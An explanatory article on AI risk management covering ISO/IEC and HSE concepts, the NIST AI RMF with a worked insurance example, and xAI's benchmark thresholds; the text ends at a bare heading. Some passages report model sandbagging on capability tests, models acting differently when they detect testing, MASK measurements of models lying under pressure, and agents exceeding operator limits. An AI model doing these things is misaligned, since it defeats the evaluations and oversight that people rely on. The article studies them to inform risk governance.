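# AI risk management beyond benchmark scores

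## Risk, residual risk and what a benchmark score can tell

AI risk management means deciding which harms from an AI system matter, finding out how likely and how bad they are, reducing them, and then deciding whether to go ahead despite the risk that remains. Companies that train AI models do this work, and so do the hospitals, banks and government departments that use them. Engineers and regulators developed most of the vocabulary before AI, for factories, power stations and household appliances. But the usual measuring tool, the benchmark, comes from AI research. It is a set of test questions that yields a score, and people easily mistake a good score for a finding that a system is safe enough to use.

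### Risk and what remains of it

If a gas heater in a rented flat burns badly, it gives off carbon monoxide, which can kill a tenant in their sleep. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, so the carbon monoxide is a hazard. ISO and IEC, which are worldwide federations of national standards bodies, wrote this text, usually known as Guide 51, to advise anyone who drafts a safety standard.

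Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC break the likelihood down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the heater, these are the hours the tenant spends in the room, how often the flue blocks, and whether an alarm goes off in time. The same model of heater can therefore pose quite different risks in two flats.

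Other definitions are wider. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also combines probability with magnitude, but its *Framing Risk* (2023) counts good consequences as well as bad ones. ISO 31000, a general guideline for organisations, treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so the chance of missing a sales target counts as a risk. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to the Guide 51 meaning because it concerns harm to people. That makes it the more useful meaning for deciding whether to release a chatbot or take a fleet of cars off the road.

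Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A gas appliance still carries a small chance of poisoning after the manufacturer fits a cut-off valve, the landlord pays for a yearly check and the tenant buys an alarm. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in an online technical dictionary, distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's. This distinction matters for AI because a developer often releases a model before anyone knows what customers will build on it or which precautions they will take.

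No amount of effort can reduce risk to zero. ISO/IEC note that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which no product offers. They advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

### Tolerance, acceptance and the risk owner

Risk tolerance is the level of risk that an organisation has decided in advance to bear, or that the law allows. Risk acceptance is a decision, by someone with authority, to go ahead despite the residual risk. A landlord who reads the gas engineer's report and hands over the keys has accepted whatever risk the heater still carries. If the law sets a limit, the landlord has no authority to accept a risk above it.

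The risk owner is the named person or body answerable for a risk and for the decision to accept it. ISO's definition, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* entry, requires both accountability and authority. The tenant breathes the air but does not own the risk. The engineer who takes the readings probably knows most about the heater, but does not own the risk either, because the engineer does not decide whether to let the flat.

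### The standard sequence

ISO 31000 and Guide 51 describe much the same loop. ISO's *Risk management* page lists a committee draft of ISO 31000 that will replace the 2018 edition. Together, the two documents give six steps.

1. Set criteria. The organisation writes down how much risk it will bear, and how it will measure that risk, before it looks at any results.
2. Identify. It lists the likely users, the intended use, the misuse that it could reasonably foresee, and the hazards at each stage from installation to disposal. A tenant who stuffs a towel into a draughty air vent in January is foreseeable misuse.
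3. Analyse. It estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be.
4. Evaluate. It compares those estimates with the criteria.
5. Reduce. Where the risk exceeds the tolerance, it adds safeguards or changes the design.
6. Reassess. It estimates the risk again with the safeguards in place, and repeats the loop until the risk is tolerable or it abandons the product.

Criteria come first because an organisation that picks its limit after seeing the results can always find one that the results meet. Ziosi and colleagues observe that frontier developers find it hard to treat their objectives as fixed, because findings from the later stages keep feeding back into them. That seems a good reason to revise criteria openly, with dates and explanations, but not to go without them.

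To reduce risk, ISO/IEC put inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because guards can fail or be bypassed and people may not follow instructions. For example, an electric heater produces no carbon monoxide. A cut-off valve on a gas heater usually works, but a warning sticker works only if the tenant follows it. A chatbot's usage policy is like the sticker because it relies on users to follow it.

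### As low as reasonably practicable

Risk criteria can have more than one threshold. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, traces the scheme to a 1992 paper on nuclear power stations, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* described it in detail in 2001.

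The top band is unacceptable. HSE rules out an activity there whatever its benefits, unless someone can modify it to reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. The bottom band is broadly acceptable. People regard these risks as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually press for further reductions. The tolerable band lies between them. People put up with these risks for a benefit, such as a job or a supply of electricity, but they expect someone to assess the risk properly and review it from time to time, and those responsible to keep it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

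To explain what counts as reasonably practicable, HSE cites *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a case about whether a mine operator should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it. Regulators can favour safety by requiring a measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. The judgement about a risk in the middle band can therefore change over time. When carbon monoxide alarms become cheap, a heater without one may fail the test that it passed the year before.

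HSE gives rough figures for the yearly risk of death. A risk of one in a million marks the line between broadly acceptable and tolerable. Risks become unacceptable at about one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. HSE adds that these are guidelines to be read with common sense, and that the upper limits are rarely the deciding factor in practice.

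Between 1994 and 1999, the yearly risk of death from household gas in Great Britain, whether by fire, explosion or carbon monoxide, averaged one in 1,510,000, or just under 40 deaths a year in a population of roughly 57 million. On that figure alone, gas belonged in the bottom risk band and HSE could have taken no further action. But HSE took enforcement action and ran publicity campaigns, because some of the incidents happened in homes where unscrupulous landlords had skipped simple safety checks, often at the expense of young tenants. The average was correct, but it covered the whole population, including everyone with a well-kept boiler, so it did not show how much higher the risk was for people in the homes where checks had been skipped.

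The scheme is still in force. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and said it had no intention of changing the principles behind the three bands. The scheme does not set a numerical limit for acceptable risk from AI. The draft European standard *AI Risk Management*, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released for comment in May 2026, requires providers of AI systems to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the level.

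### What a static benchmark does well

A static benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule. The items may be multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science or short programming tasks. Software gives each item to the model, grades the answer, often with the help of a second language model, and adds up the results to get a score. "Evaluation" is a broader term for any test of a system's abilities or behaviour, including attacks by expert testers and trials with users.

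Benchmarks are useful for managing risk. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) credits automated tests with scale and consistency. It is shared guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. If a developer gives an old and a new model the same items under the same conditions and grades both the same way, a clear difference in score probably reflects a difference between the models. Benchmarks can also show whether a known failure has returned. Once a model has given a dangerous answer, its developer can turn the episode into a test item and run it on every later version, which engineers call a regression test.

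Benchmark scores are also repeatable if testers take some care. A model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so careful testers run each item several times and report the spread. In 2026, NIST set out better statistical methods for this, using results from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks. Benchmarks also take few resources to run. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published that January, NIST recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

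Some of the shortcomings of benchmarks are technical. A benchmark saturates when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. Contamination occurs when a model was trained on the test items, or on others in the same format, and so scores higher than it would on new ones. A low score may only show that the testers prompted the model badly, and for a dangerous ability, underestimating the model is more worrying than overestimating it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that evaluators who automate their grading tend to drift towards measuring what a machine can grade instead of what they wanted to know.

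Even a clean benchmark leaves out a lot about how a system fails. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. The tests comprised more than 500 benchmark runs, with each task given five times. Of two agents with identical accuracy, one might fail on the same few tasks every time, so that its operator could avoid assigning it those tasks, while the other might fail on different tasks in each run. Accuracy also counts all failures equally, whether the agent returned its results in the wrong format or deleted a production database. Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability barely improved.

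### From a score to a decision

Suppose a model answers 98 of every 100 questions correctly on a test of medicine doses. A hospital director deciding whether to let staff use the model learns only a little about the risk from that score.

The score leaves out the setting in which the system will be used. If a pharmacist checks every answer, most errors will go no further, whereas a patient alone at home may act on them. Princeton University researchers similarly say that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. The score also leaves out the number of people exposed. If the 2% error rate carried over from the test to real use, 50 questions a day would produce one wrong answer daily, and a million questions would produce 20,000. Nor does the score show how severe the errors are. The two wrong answers in a hundred could be harmless roundings or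 tenfold overdoses. The director would also want to know the benefits, including what staff or patients do now when they have nobody to ask.

Ziosi and colleagues write that benchmark results "alone cannot express risk". These results describe what a system can do, but risk depends on what then happens to people.

Even a full estimate of the risk would not determine whether to accept it. HSE describes risk assessment as a tool to inform its decisions, and it then adds judgements about policy. For example, a regulator may act because many people are affected, even if the expected harm to any one person may be low. HSE illustrates this with the British rules that make hard hats compulsory on construction sites. On nuclear power, HSE confined itself to the safeguards that stations should have and left Parliament to weigh the benefits against the risks.

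Standards list assessing results and judging residual risk as separate tasks. The information-security standard from ISO/IEC (2022) has separate clauses for comparing results with the criteria, approval by risk owners, and accepting the residual risk. The European draft on AI also covers testing and the evaluation of residual risk under separate headings.

Ziosi and colleagues find that most frontier developers state their limits as capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards. US aviation guidance can limit risk more directly, saying that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody has the accident records to set such a limit for a frontier model, but a capability threshold at least commits the developer to act at a point that others can check. That makes test scores a reasonable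 trigger for more safeguards or closer scrutiny. They are much weaker grounds for accepting a risk, because they leave out who might misuse the model, against whom, and with what defences in the way.

Someone therefore has to connect the measurements to the decision. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets its policies and risk tolerance and names the people responsible for each risk. Under "map", it works out where the system will operate, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. Under "measure", it uses benchmarks and other tools to test for those risks and track them. Under "manage", it decides what to do about them, which may mean adding safeguards, accepting the remaining risk, or stopping.

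## The NIST framework: govern, map, measure and manage

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. Congress had directed NIST to develop the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) mentions three workshops and public comments on two drafts during its development. Companies and public bodies may use as much or as little of the framework as they like.

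NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result, such as that the organisation has determined and documented its risk tolerances (Map 1.5), and leaves the method open. NIST's online Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory, and readers can use as many or as few as they need. Organisations can carry out the functions in any order, but NIST expects most to set up governance first, then map, then measure and manage, and to go back whenever something changes.

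A hypothetical home insurer shows how the four functions fit together. It wants a model to handle 10,000 claims a month, and the model wrongly rejects 0.5% of them, or 50 claims. Staff review each rejection before the letter goes out and catch 70% of the mistakes. That still leaves 15 households a month without money the insurer owes them, which is more than the limit of ten it set in advance.

### Govern: who may decide

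Governing starts before anyone proposes a system. Govern 1.3 covers the procedures for deciding how much risk management a system needs, given the organisation's risk tolerance. NIST's *Govern*, a chapter of the Playbook, describes a typical method of estimating a harm's impact and likelihood, multiplying the two or combining them in words, and placing the result on a scale such as red, amber and green. The insurer's board rates the wrongful refusal of a claim as red, because the household may have nowhere dry to sleep. Under the board's policy, any system that can refuse a claim needs a numerical limit, a test by people who did not build it, and a named risk owner.

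Govern 2.1 concerns roles and lines of communication. The Playbook suggests managing the testers separately from the developers, and notes that in some organisations testers report through the risk department or directly to executives. People who have spent a year building a model have an interest in seeing it pass, and NIST mentions groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy as the biases to guard against. At the insurer, the data science team builds the model, the testing team reports to the chief risk officer, and the claims director owns the risk.

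Under Govern 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Executives can declare the tolerances and delegate power and money to the levels below them. At the insurer, the board's risk committee sets the limit for each system. The claims director may approve any use of a model within that limit, but none beyond it. The duty manager on the claims floor may switch a model off without asking anyone, because an unnecessary stop only slows claims for a few days.

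NIST does not say how senior the person who accepts a risk must be, so each organisation has to decide. It is better to decide early, because close to a launch date, whoever wants to launch will usually find someone willing to accept the risk.

### Map: what could go wrong, and whether to build at all

At the insurer, the claims director leads the mapping, with claims handlers, a lawyer and a consumer group.

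Map 3.2 covers the costs of errors, including costs other than money, and ties them to risk tolerance. When a claim is wrongly rejected, a family with a burst pipe pays for a hotel or spends evenings on the phone, and an elderly customer may give up. Under Map 5.1, the team estimates how likely and how large each impact is. NIST lists the evidence it might use: the expected use, earlier uses of similar systems, public reports of incidents, and comments from people outside the team. A wrongly rejected claim for a stolen bicycle and one for a burned-out kitchen would each count as one error, so the team decides that the largest claims, which are not among the 10,000, will always go to senior staff.

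The risk committee can now set the tolerance for this system, as Map 1.5 provides. It chooses ten wrongful rejections a month because it does not want the model to do worse than handlers working without one. The claims director believes those handlers wrongly reject about 0.1% of such claims, which would be ten in 10,000, but the insurer has never checked this figure. NIST says that a system meant to replace human work needs some human baseline for comparison, and warns that one is hard to construct because machines perform tasks differently.

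After mapping, an organization makes what NIST calls "an initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. No test results exist yet, but a project can reasonably end here. For example, if customers mostly complain about waiting for builders' quotes, a model that reads claims faster will not help them. The insurer's customers complain about the claims department itself, so the claims director approves building and testing the model, but not on live claims.

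### Measure: testing against the tolerance

Under Measure 1.1, an organisation chooses measurements for the most significant risks first. The testing team runs the model on 20,000 past claims for which senior handlers have established the right answer. The model wrongly rejects 100 of them, or 0.5%.

NIST wants test results to include measures of uncertainty. With 100 errors in 20,000 claims, the true error rate is probably between 0.41% and 0.61%, or 41 to 61 wrongful rejections in a month of 10,000 claims. If the team had tested only 2,000 claims and found ten errors, it would have reported the same 0.5%, but the true number of wrongful rejections could easily have been anywhere from 24 to 92 a month.

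Measure 2.3 calls for tests under conditions similar to those in which the system will run, and this applies to the reviewers as much as to the model. The testers add unmarked cases of known wrongful rejection to the handlers' normal daily work, and the handlers catch 70%. Handlers who knew about the test and had plenty of time would probably have caught more, but the insurer would have learned little about how they perform on a busy day.

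The team also checks which customers the remaining errors affect. The Playbook suggests setting acceptable limits for performance, such as limits on how errors are distributed. An average of 15 affected customers could hide a problem if most of them filled in the form in Spanish, much as Britain's average for gas deaths hid the homes with neglected boilers.

Under Measure 2.6, the organisation demonstrates before deployment that the system is safe, that its residual risk does not exceed the tolerance, and that it can fail safely, particularly outside the limits of its knowledge. For the insurer, failing safely means that the model passes an unfamiliar kind of claim to a person instead of rejecting it. The model does that well enough, but it still leaves 15 wrongful rejections against a tolerance of ten, so the head of testing reports that it has failed.

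The test cannot measure some risks. Reviewers may stop reading closely after a year of mostly agreeing with the model, which a trial of a few weeks cannot show. The insurer also cannot count the customers who take a wrongful rejection as final and never complain. Under Measure 1.1, organisations should document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, and NIST adds that failing to measure a risk does not imply that it is either high or low. Without such a record, people tend to stop discussing unmeasured risks and act as if they were zero.

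Under Measure 3.1, named people regularly look for new and unexpected risks as well as known ones. Under Measure 3.2, the organisation considers how to track risks for which it has no good metric. The insurer's testers put both of their unmeasured risks in the risk register and assign someone to watch each. As a partial substitute for measurement, they also propose that a second handler review a sample of rejected claims every month and decide each one without seeing the first decision.

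### Manage: limit the model or accept 15

In Manage 1.1, an organization decides whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on this function, recommends formally weighing the risks against the benefits and notes that AI may not be the right solution for a given task. Manage 1.3 lists four responses to a high-priority risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it.

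The insurer could avoid the risk by dropping the model. It could transfer the risk by buying the model from a supplier that agrees to pay compensation for wrongful rejections, but the same 15 households would still be wrongly rejected.

The claims director prefers to mitigate. If the model handles only 6,000 claims a month, similar to those in the test, it will wrongly reject about 30. Reviewers will catch 21 of them, leaving nine, which is within the tolerance, so the director has the authority to approve this plan alone.

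The claims director, the data scientists and the testers cannot accept 15, but the risk committee could, because it set the limit of ten and can change it, provided that no law or regulator imposes a stricter one. If it does, it should record the new figure, the reasons and the date, and put its name to the decision. Nothing in the framework forbids raising the limit, and doing so might be the better choice, depending on a number that the insurer has so far only guessed.

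Under the claims director's plan, 4,000 claims go back to handlers working alone, who also make mistakes. The table shows the model's and handlers' combined wrongful rejections per month, first if the handlers' error rate is 0.1%, as the claims director believes, and then if it is 0.3%.

| Plan | Left by the model after review | Total if handlers err on 0.1% | Total if handlers err on 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
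| Model handles all 10,000 claims | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Model handles 6,000 claims | 9 | 13 | 21 |
| No model | 0 | 10 | 30 |

If the handlers err on 0.3% of claims, limiting the model meets the tolerance but leaves customers worse off, with 21 wrongful rejections instead of 15. The committee would then do better to accept 15 openly. If the handlers err on only 0.1%, the safest plan is to use no model, and the case for using one depends on its benefits, such as an answer in a day instead of three weeks. Manage 2.1 covers this comparison because it includes considering workable alternatives to AI. The insurer should measure its handlers' error rate before it chooses a plan.

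The tolerance also limits only the number of wrongful rejections, not the rate. The insurer has reduced the number of people exposed to the model without making it more accurate, so each customer whose claim goes to the model still has a 0.15% chance of a wrongful rejection after review. A careful committee would limit the rate as well.

Suppose the check confirms 0.1% and the claims director approves the model for 6,000 claims because of the faster answers. Under Manage 1.4, the insurer documents the residual risk that its customers face. The Playbook suggests marking which risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or barely reduced. The insurer's register lists nine expected wrongful rejections a month as accepted by the claims director, with the date. In each rejection letter, the insurer states that it used a model in the decision and explains how to have a person look at the claim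 again.

### After launch

Manage 4.1 covers the monitoring plan, including appeals, ways to override the system, incident response and eventual retirement. The insurer's plan centres on the monthly recheck, in which a second handler re-decides 200 of the roughly 900 rejections that stand each month. If nine of the 900 are wrong, the sample will contain about two of them, and a month with four may mean nothing. The insurer sets its alarm at six. Chance alone would produce six or more in about one month in 60. If the true number of wrongful rejections tripled, the alarm would go off in more than half of all months.

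The plan also includes repeating the reviewers' test every quarter, because the model's 30 wrongful rejections stay within the tolerance only while reviewers catch at least two-thirds of them. If the share they catch fell from 70% to 60%, they would miss 12, which is above the tolerance.

In the fourth month, a storm damages several thousand roofs. Out-of-state repair firms send invoices in a format new to the model, which flags them as forgeries. The recheck finds eight wrongful rejections in 200. Nobody had anticipated this risk. Manage 2.3 calls for a procedure for handling previously unknown risks. Manage 2.4 requires a way to override, disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and people who know they are responsible for doing so. The duty manager switches the model off that afternoon, and handlers take over its claims.

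NIST suggests that after a shutdown the organisation preserve the evidence, look for the root cause, and apply criteria for putting the system back into use. The insurer's testers trace the problem to the invoices and assemble 300 storm claims with the new format. The claims director will restart the model only after it passes a test on these claims as well as the original test, and the testers will run the 300 claims as a regression test on every later version. Under Manage 4.2, NIST asks organisations to build improvements of this kind into their updates.

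Manage 4.3 concerns telling people about errors. The insurer reopens every claim that the model rejected after the storm and writes to the customers. The Playbook also recommends keeping a database of errors and near misses, with dates, severity and responses, and sharing this information with other organisations that run similar systems. Sharing is useful here because other insurers will be receiving the same invoices.

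### When development and deployment should cease

NIST's best-known statement about stopping comes in a passage on setting priorities, in a chapter before the subcategories. NIST writes that if an AI system presents unacceptable levels of negative risk, the organisation should stop developing and deploying it "in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Its examples are cases where serious damage is about to happen, severe harm is already under way, or there is a risk of catastrophe.

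The passage covers development, so it applies even to a model that is still in the laboratory. An imminent harm or a catastrophic risk is enough reason to stop, even if no one has been hurt yet. The word "until" means the pause ends once a condition is met. Stopping "in a safe manner" takes preparation. The insurer could switch off its model in an afternoon because it still employed handlers who knew how to do the work. If it had dismissed them, stopping would have left thousands of claims unanswered, and the insurer might have hesitated to stop at all.

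NIST does not specify who decides that a risk is unacceptable, or by what measure. It says that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not resolved how to specify a tolerance for AI risks. It gives no guidance to an organisation in that position, so developers might reach opposite conclusions about whether they may proceed without a tolerance.

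The Playbook has a lower bar for taking a system out of use. Under Manage 2.4, it may be necessary to deactivate a system when:

- its risks exceed the tolerance;
- the organisation lacks the capacity to fix it adequately;
- the available fixes do not satisfy the law or the relevant standards;
- monitoring reveals an impending risk and nobody can find or apply a fix in time.

Under the Playbook, fifteen wrongful rejections a month can be reason enough to act because they exceed the limit of ten. This is true even though they are not a catastrophe and people could disagree about whether they are a severe harm.

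*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, offers newer advice for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. It covers incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits set by their operator. Its ten practices, which are also voluntary, include shutting down the undesired activity, and verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work.

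### The criticism that nobody gets permission

Saparning (2026) objects in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that the framework contains no thresholds or decision rules, so an organisation could comply with all of it and still not know whether its system was safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. Saparning contrasts this with aviation, where regulators issue airworthiness certificates, and banking, where they impose capital requirements. A company that follows the NIST framework describes its risks and plans how to reduce them, but it does not receive a licence to operate.

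Saparning would have a scoring system issue the licence. It would rate each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and professional norms, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. The deployment would pass only if its lowest score reached a threshold for that jurisdiction and field, and the authorities could revoke the certificate after a serious incident. (Saparning defines the risk dimension as the probability and severity of harm, yet requires high scores, so presumably 100 stands for the least harm.)

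The main defence of the framework's lack of a risk threshold is that NIST wrote it for organisations of all sizes and made it "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". No single threshold could suit an insurer, a hospital and a company that recommends songs. The framework is also voluntary, so binding permission has to come from a body with legal powers. NIST tells organisations to follow their sector's rules on risk tolerance where these exist, and sector regulators can supply detail that a general framework lacks. The US bank regulator OCC (2026), for instance, has given its examiners a framework with illustrative risk tiers for banks' use of AI.

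The framework does have a decision rule, though an incomplete one. Under Measure 2.6, the residual risk must not exceed the tolerance, but the organisation that wants to deploy the system sets that tolerance. If the insurer's committee had chosen 20 instead of 10, the model would have passed with 15 and no limits would have been needed. Saparning is right that this is a serious gap where the people who bear the risk have no say in the number. A licensing scheme would let a public authority choose the number, which may well be an improvement, but the authority would still have to justify its choice.

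### Profiles for general-purpose models and infrastructure

A profile adapts the framework to one kind of system or one sector. NIST released a profile for generative AI in July 2024. In January 2025, researchers mostly based at the University of California, Berkeley published version 1.1 of a more demanding profile, independently of NIST. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is mainly for developers of the largest models.

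Mapping is especially hard for such developers. The insurer knows that its model will read home insurance claims, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything that customers will do with it. Barrett and colleagues therefore ask developers to identify reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to consider whether the model could cause catastrophic harm. They also want expert testers to attack the model to find dangerous abilities that nobody planned. Version 1.1 adds material on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test of dangerous capabilities, so a low score could be falsely reassuring.

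The profile gives more weight to decisions than the original framework does. Barrett and colleagues choose high-priority steps as the minimum for any user. They say developers should set risk-tolerance thresholds under Map 1.5 to prevent unacceptable risks, and they quote NIST's passage on ceasing development and deployment. Developers should also check or update all the high-priority steps at every go/no-go decision, especially before a major stage of development or a major investment. A company would then decide whether to proceed before an expensive training run as well as before release, when it has already spent the money and has more reason to go ahead. To reduce risk, the profile recommends measures such as independent audits, scaling up in increments and releasing a model in stages.

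Barrett and colleagues also divide the work between companies. Each company should take on the tasks for which it has the necessary information and ability, or substantially more of them than the other companies have. If the insurer built its claims system on a general-purpose model, the model's developer would test for dangerous abilities, and the insurer would test for wrongly rejected claims.

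NIST is preparing a profile for critical infrastructure. The project's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, announces a concept note dated 7 April 2026 and says the profile will guide operators towards specific risk management practices. According to the trade publication Tech Jack Solutions, its intended readers include energy, water and transport operators, and a concept note is a non-binding, early invitation to comment.

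### The revision

The framework is under revision. NIST reports that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Diversity, equity and inclusion has its own category, Govern 3, which includes a call for diverse teams to inform decisions about risk. None of the three topics appears in the subcategories on tolerance, executive responsibility, residual risk and deactivation, so NIST could follow the order without changing how the framework assigns decisions, though it could also change more than the order requires.

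At the end of August 2026, more than a year after the order, NIST said the update was still under way and that it would revise the Playbook afterwards. The framework's name may also change. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name* that on 29 September 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, while leaving existing legal definitions unchanged for now. On 30 September, NIST's long-standing AI topic page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still used the framework's existing name.

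Some of the unfinished work concerns incidents. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting that drew more than 400 participants. NIST's plans include guidance on sharing information about incidents and on how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility for them. For example, an insurer that bought its claims model from another company would need to know, on the afternoon of the storm, which company had to find the fault and which had to write to the customers.

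## xAI's use of benchmark thresholds to accept risk

Elon Musk's company xAI develops the chatbot Grok. The company now belongs to SpaceX and rebranded as SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Most frontier developers use test scores to decide when a model needs more safeguards. In 2025 xAI went further and wrote two scores into its rule for accepting risk.

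### The two limits

In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) gave two "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a model:

- it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry;
- it is dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK.

Restricted queries ask for detailed help with steps that xAI considers critical to making a biological or chemical weapon, such as evading export controls on equipment. xAI wrote the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and keeps it internal. The company was particularly concerned about requests that could contribute to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It did not explain how an answer rate of 1 in 20 relates to the chance of such an event.

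xAI uses the MASK benchmark as a proxy for the risk of losing control of an AI system because it thinks a tendency to deceive may make this more likely. xAI acknowledged that realistic tests are hard to build, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

The framework also let xAI release a model despite a bad benchmark score. xAI said that for some releases, the "expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks" that a benchmark identifies. It gave the example of a model that could help cyberattackers, which it might release to trusted defenders. The example is sensible, but xAI did not specify who could make this decision or whether they had to record it. It said that it designates risk owners, who are responsible for reducing risks, but it did not mention accepting risks.

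On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) reissued the document as its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, partly to comply with a new California law. The new version kept the two limits and the passage on benefits, and added a review of benchmark results before deployment.

### How MASK works

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) present a test designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. A model that has a date wrong and repeats it is inaccurate but honest. They count a model as lying if it contradicts its own belief to make someone accept a falsehood. Because people disagree about whether language models believe anything, the researchers use a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie.

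Each test item has four steps:

1. Testers give the model a task that creates a reason to state something false, such as writing a press statement for a client.
2. They ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions.
3. A second language model reads the replies and works out which position each one takes.
4. Software compares the statement under pressure with the belief, and counts a lie if the two conflict.

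One item concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. If a model says in every neutral answer that the rate was above 5%, but writes in a campaign leaflet that it was below 5%, that counts as a lie. If the model avoids the subject in the leaflet, or has no consistent belief about it, that does not count as a lie, so a model can improve its score by being evasive. The score is the share of situations in which the model lies, and those situations were chosen to tempt it, so a rate of 49% does not mean that half of its everyday answers are false.

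Ren and colleagues list results for ten well-known models. Eight of them lied less than half the time and would have met xAI's limit, so the limit required little more than most competitors had already achieved. The two that would have failed were DeepSeek-V3, at 53.5%, and xAI's own Grok 2, at 63%.

### Grok's scores against the limit

The table shows the MASK results for later versions of Grok. Most come from xAI's model cards, which summarize test results. The figure for Grok Code Fast 1 comes from *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, and the figures for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*.

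| Model | Card or release | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% (modified test) |
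| Grok 4.20, multiple agents | April 2026 | none reported |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9% (different scoring) |

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 about a week after it published the framework, with a score more than 20 points over the limit. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company still judged the model a low risk for loss of control. Its defence was that it meant the model for coding. That is a reasonable point about exposure, but the LessWrong essay objects that xAI had stated its limit without any exception for particular uses.

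Grok 4 Fast met the limit when it reasoned before answering and failed when it did not. xAI had not specified which setting counted.

Grok 4.1 scored 49%, narrowly under the 50% threshold. On 1,000 questions, that score has a margin of error of about three points, so the true rate could have been over half. A company would have needed a score of about 47% or lower to be reasonably confident that its true rate was under 50%. The grading adds more uncertainty, because when Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, their labels differed from the automated result on about one in seven.

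xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives no MASK score for the mode in which several agents work together, because the test interferes with the agents' instructions. This is a fair technical reason for having no score, but xAI's framework at the time made a MASK score a condition of deployment, and the company offered the mode without one.

By August 2026 xAI had changed the scoring so that a reply no longer counted as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role (SpaceXAI, *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, 2026). The change is defensible, since an actor who reads out a false line is not lying. But the published figures don't show how much of the fall from 27% to 1.9% came from a more honest model and how much from more lenient scoring.

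### What 1 in 20 allows

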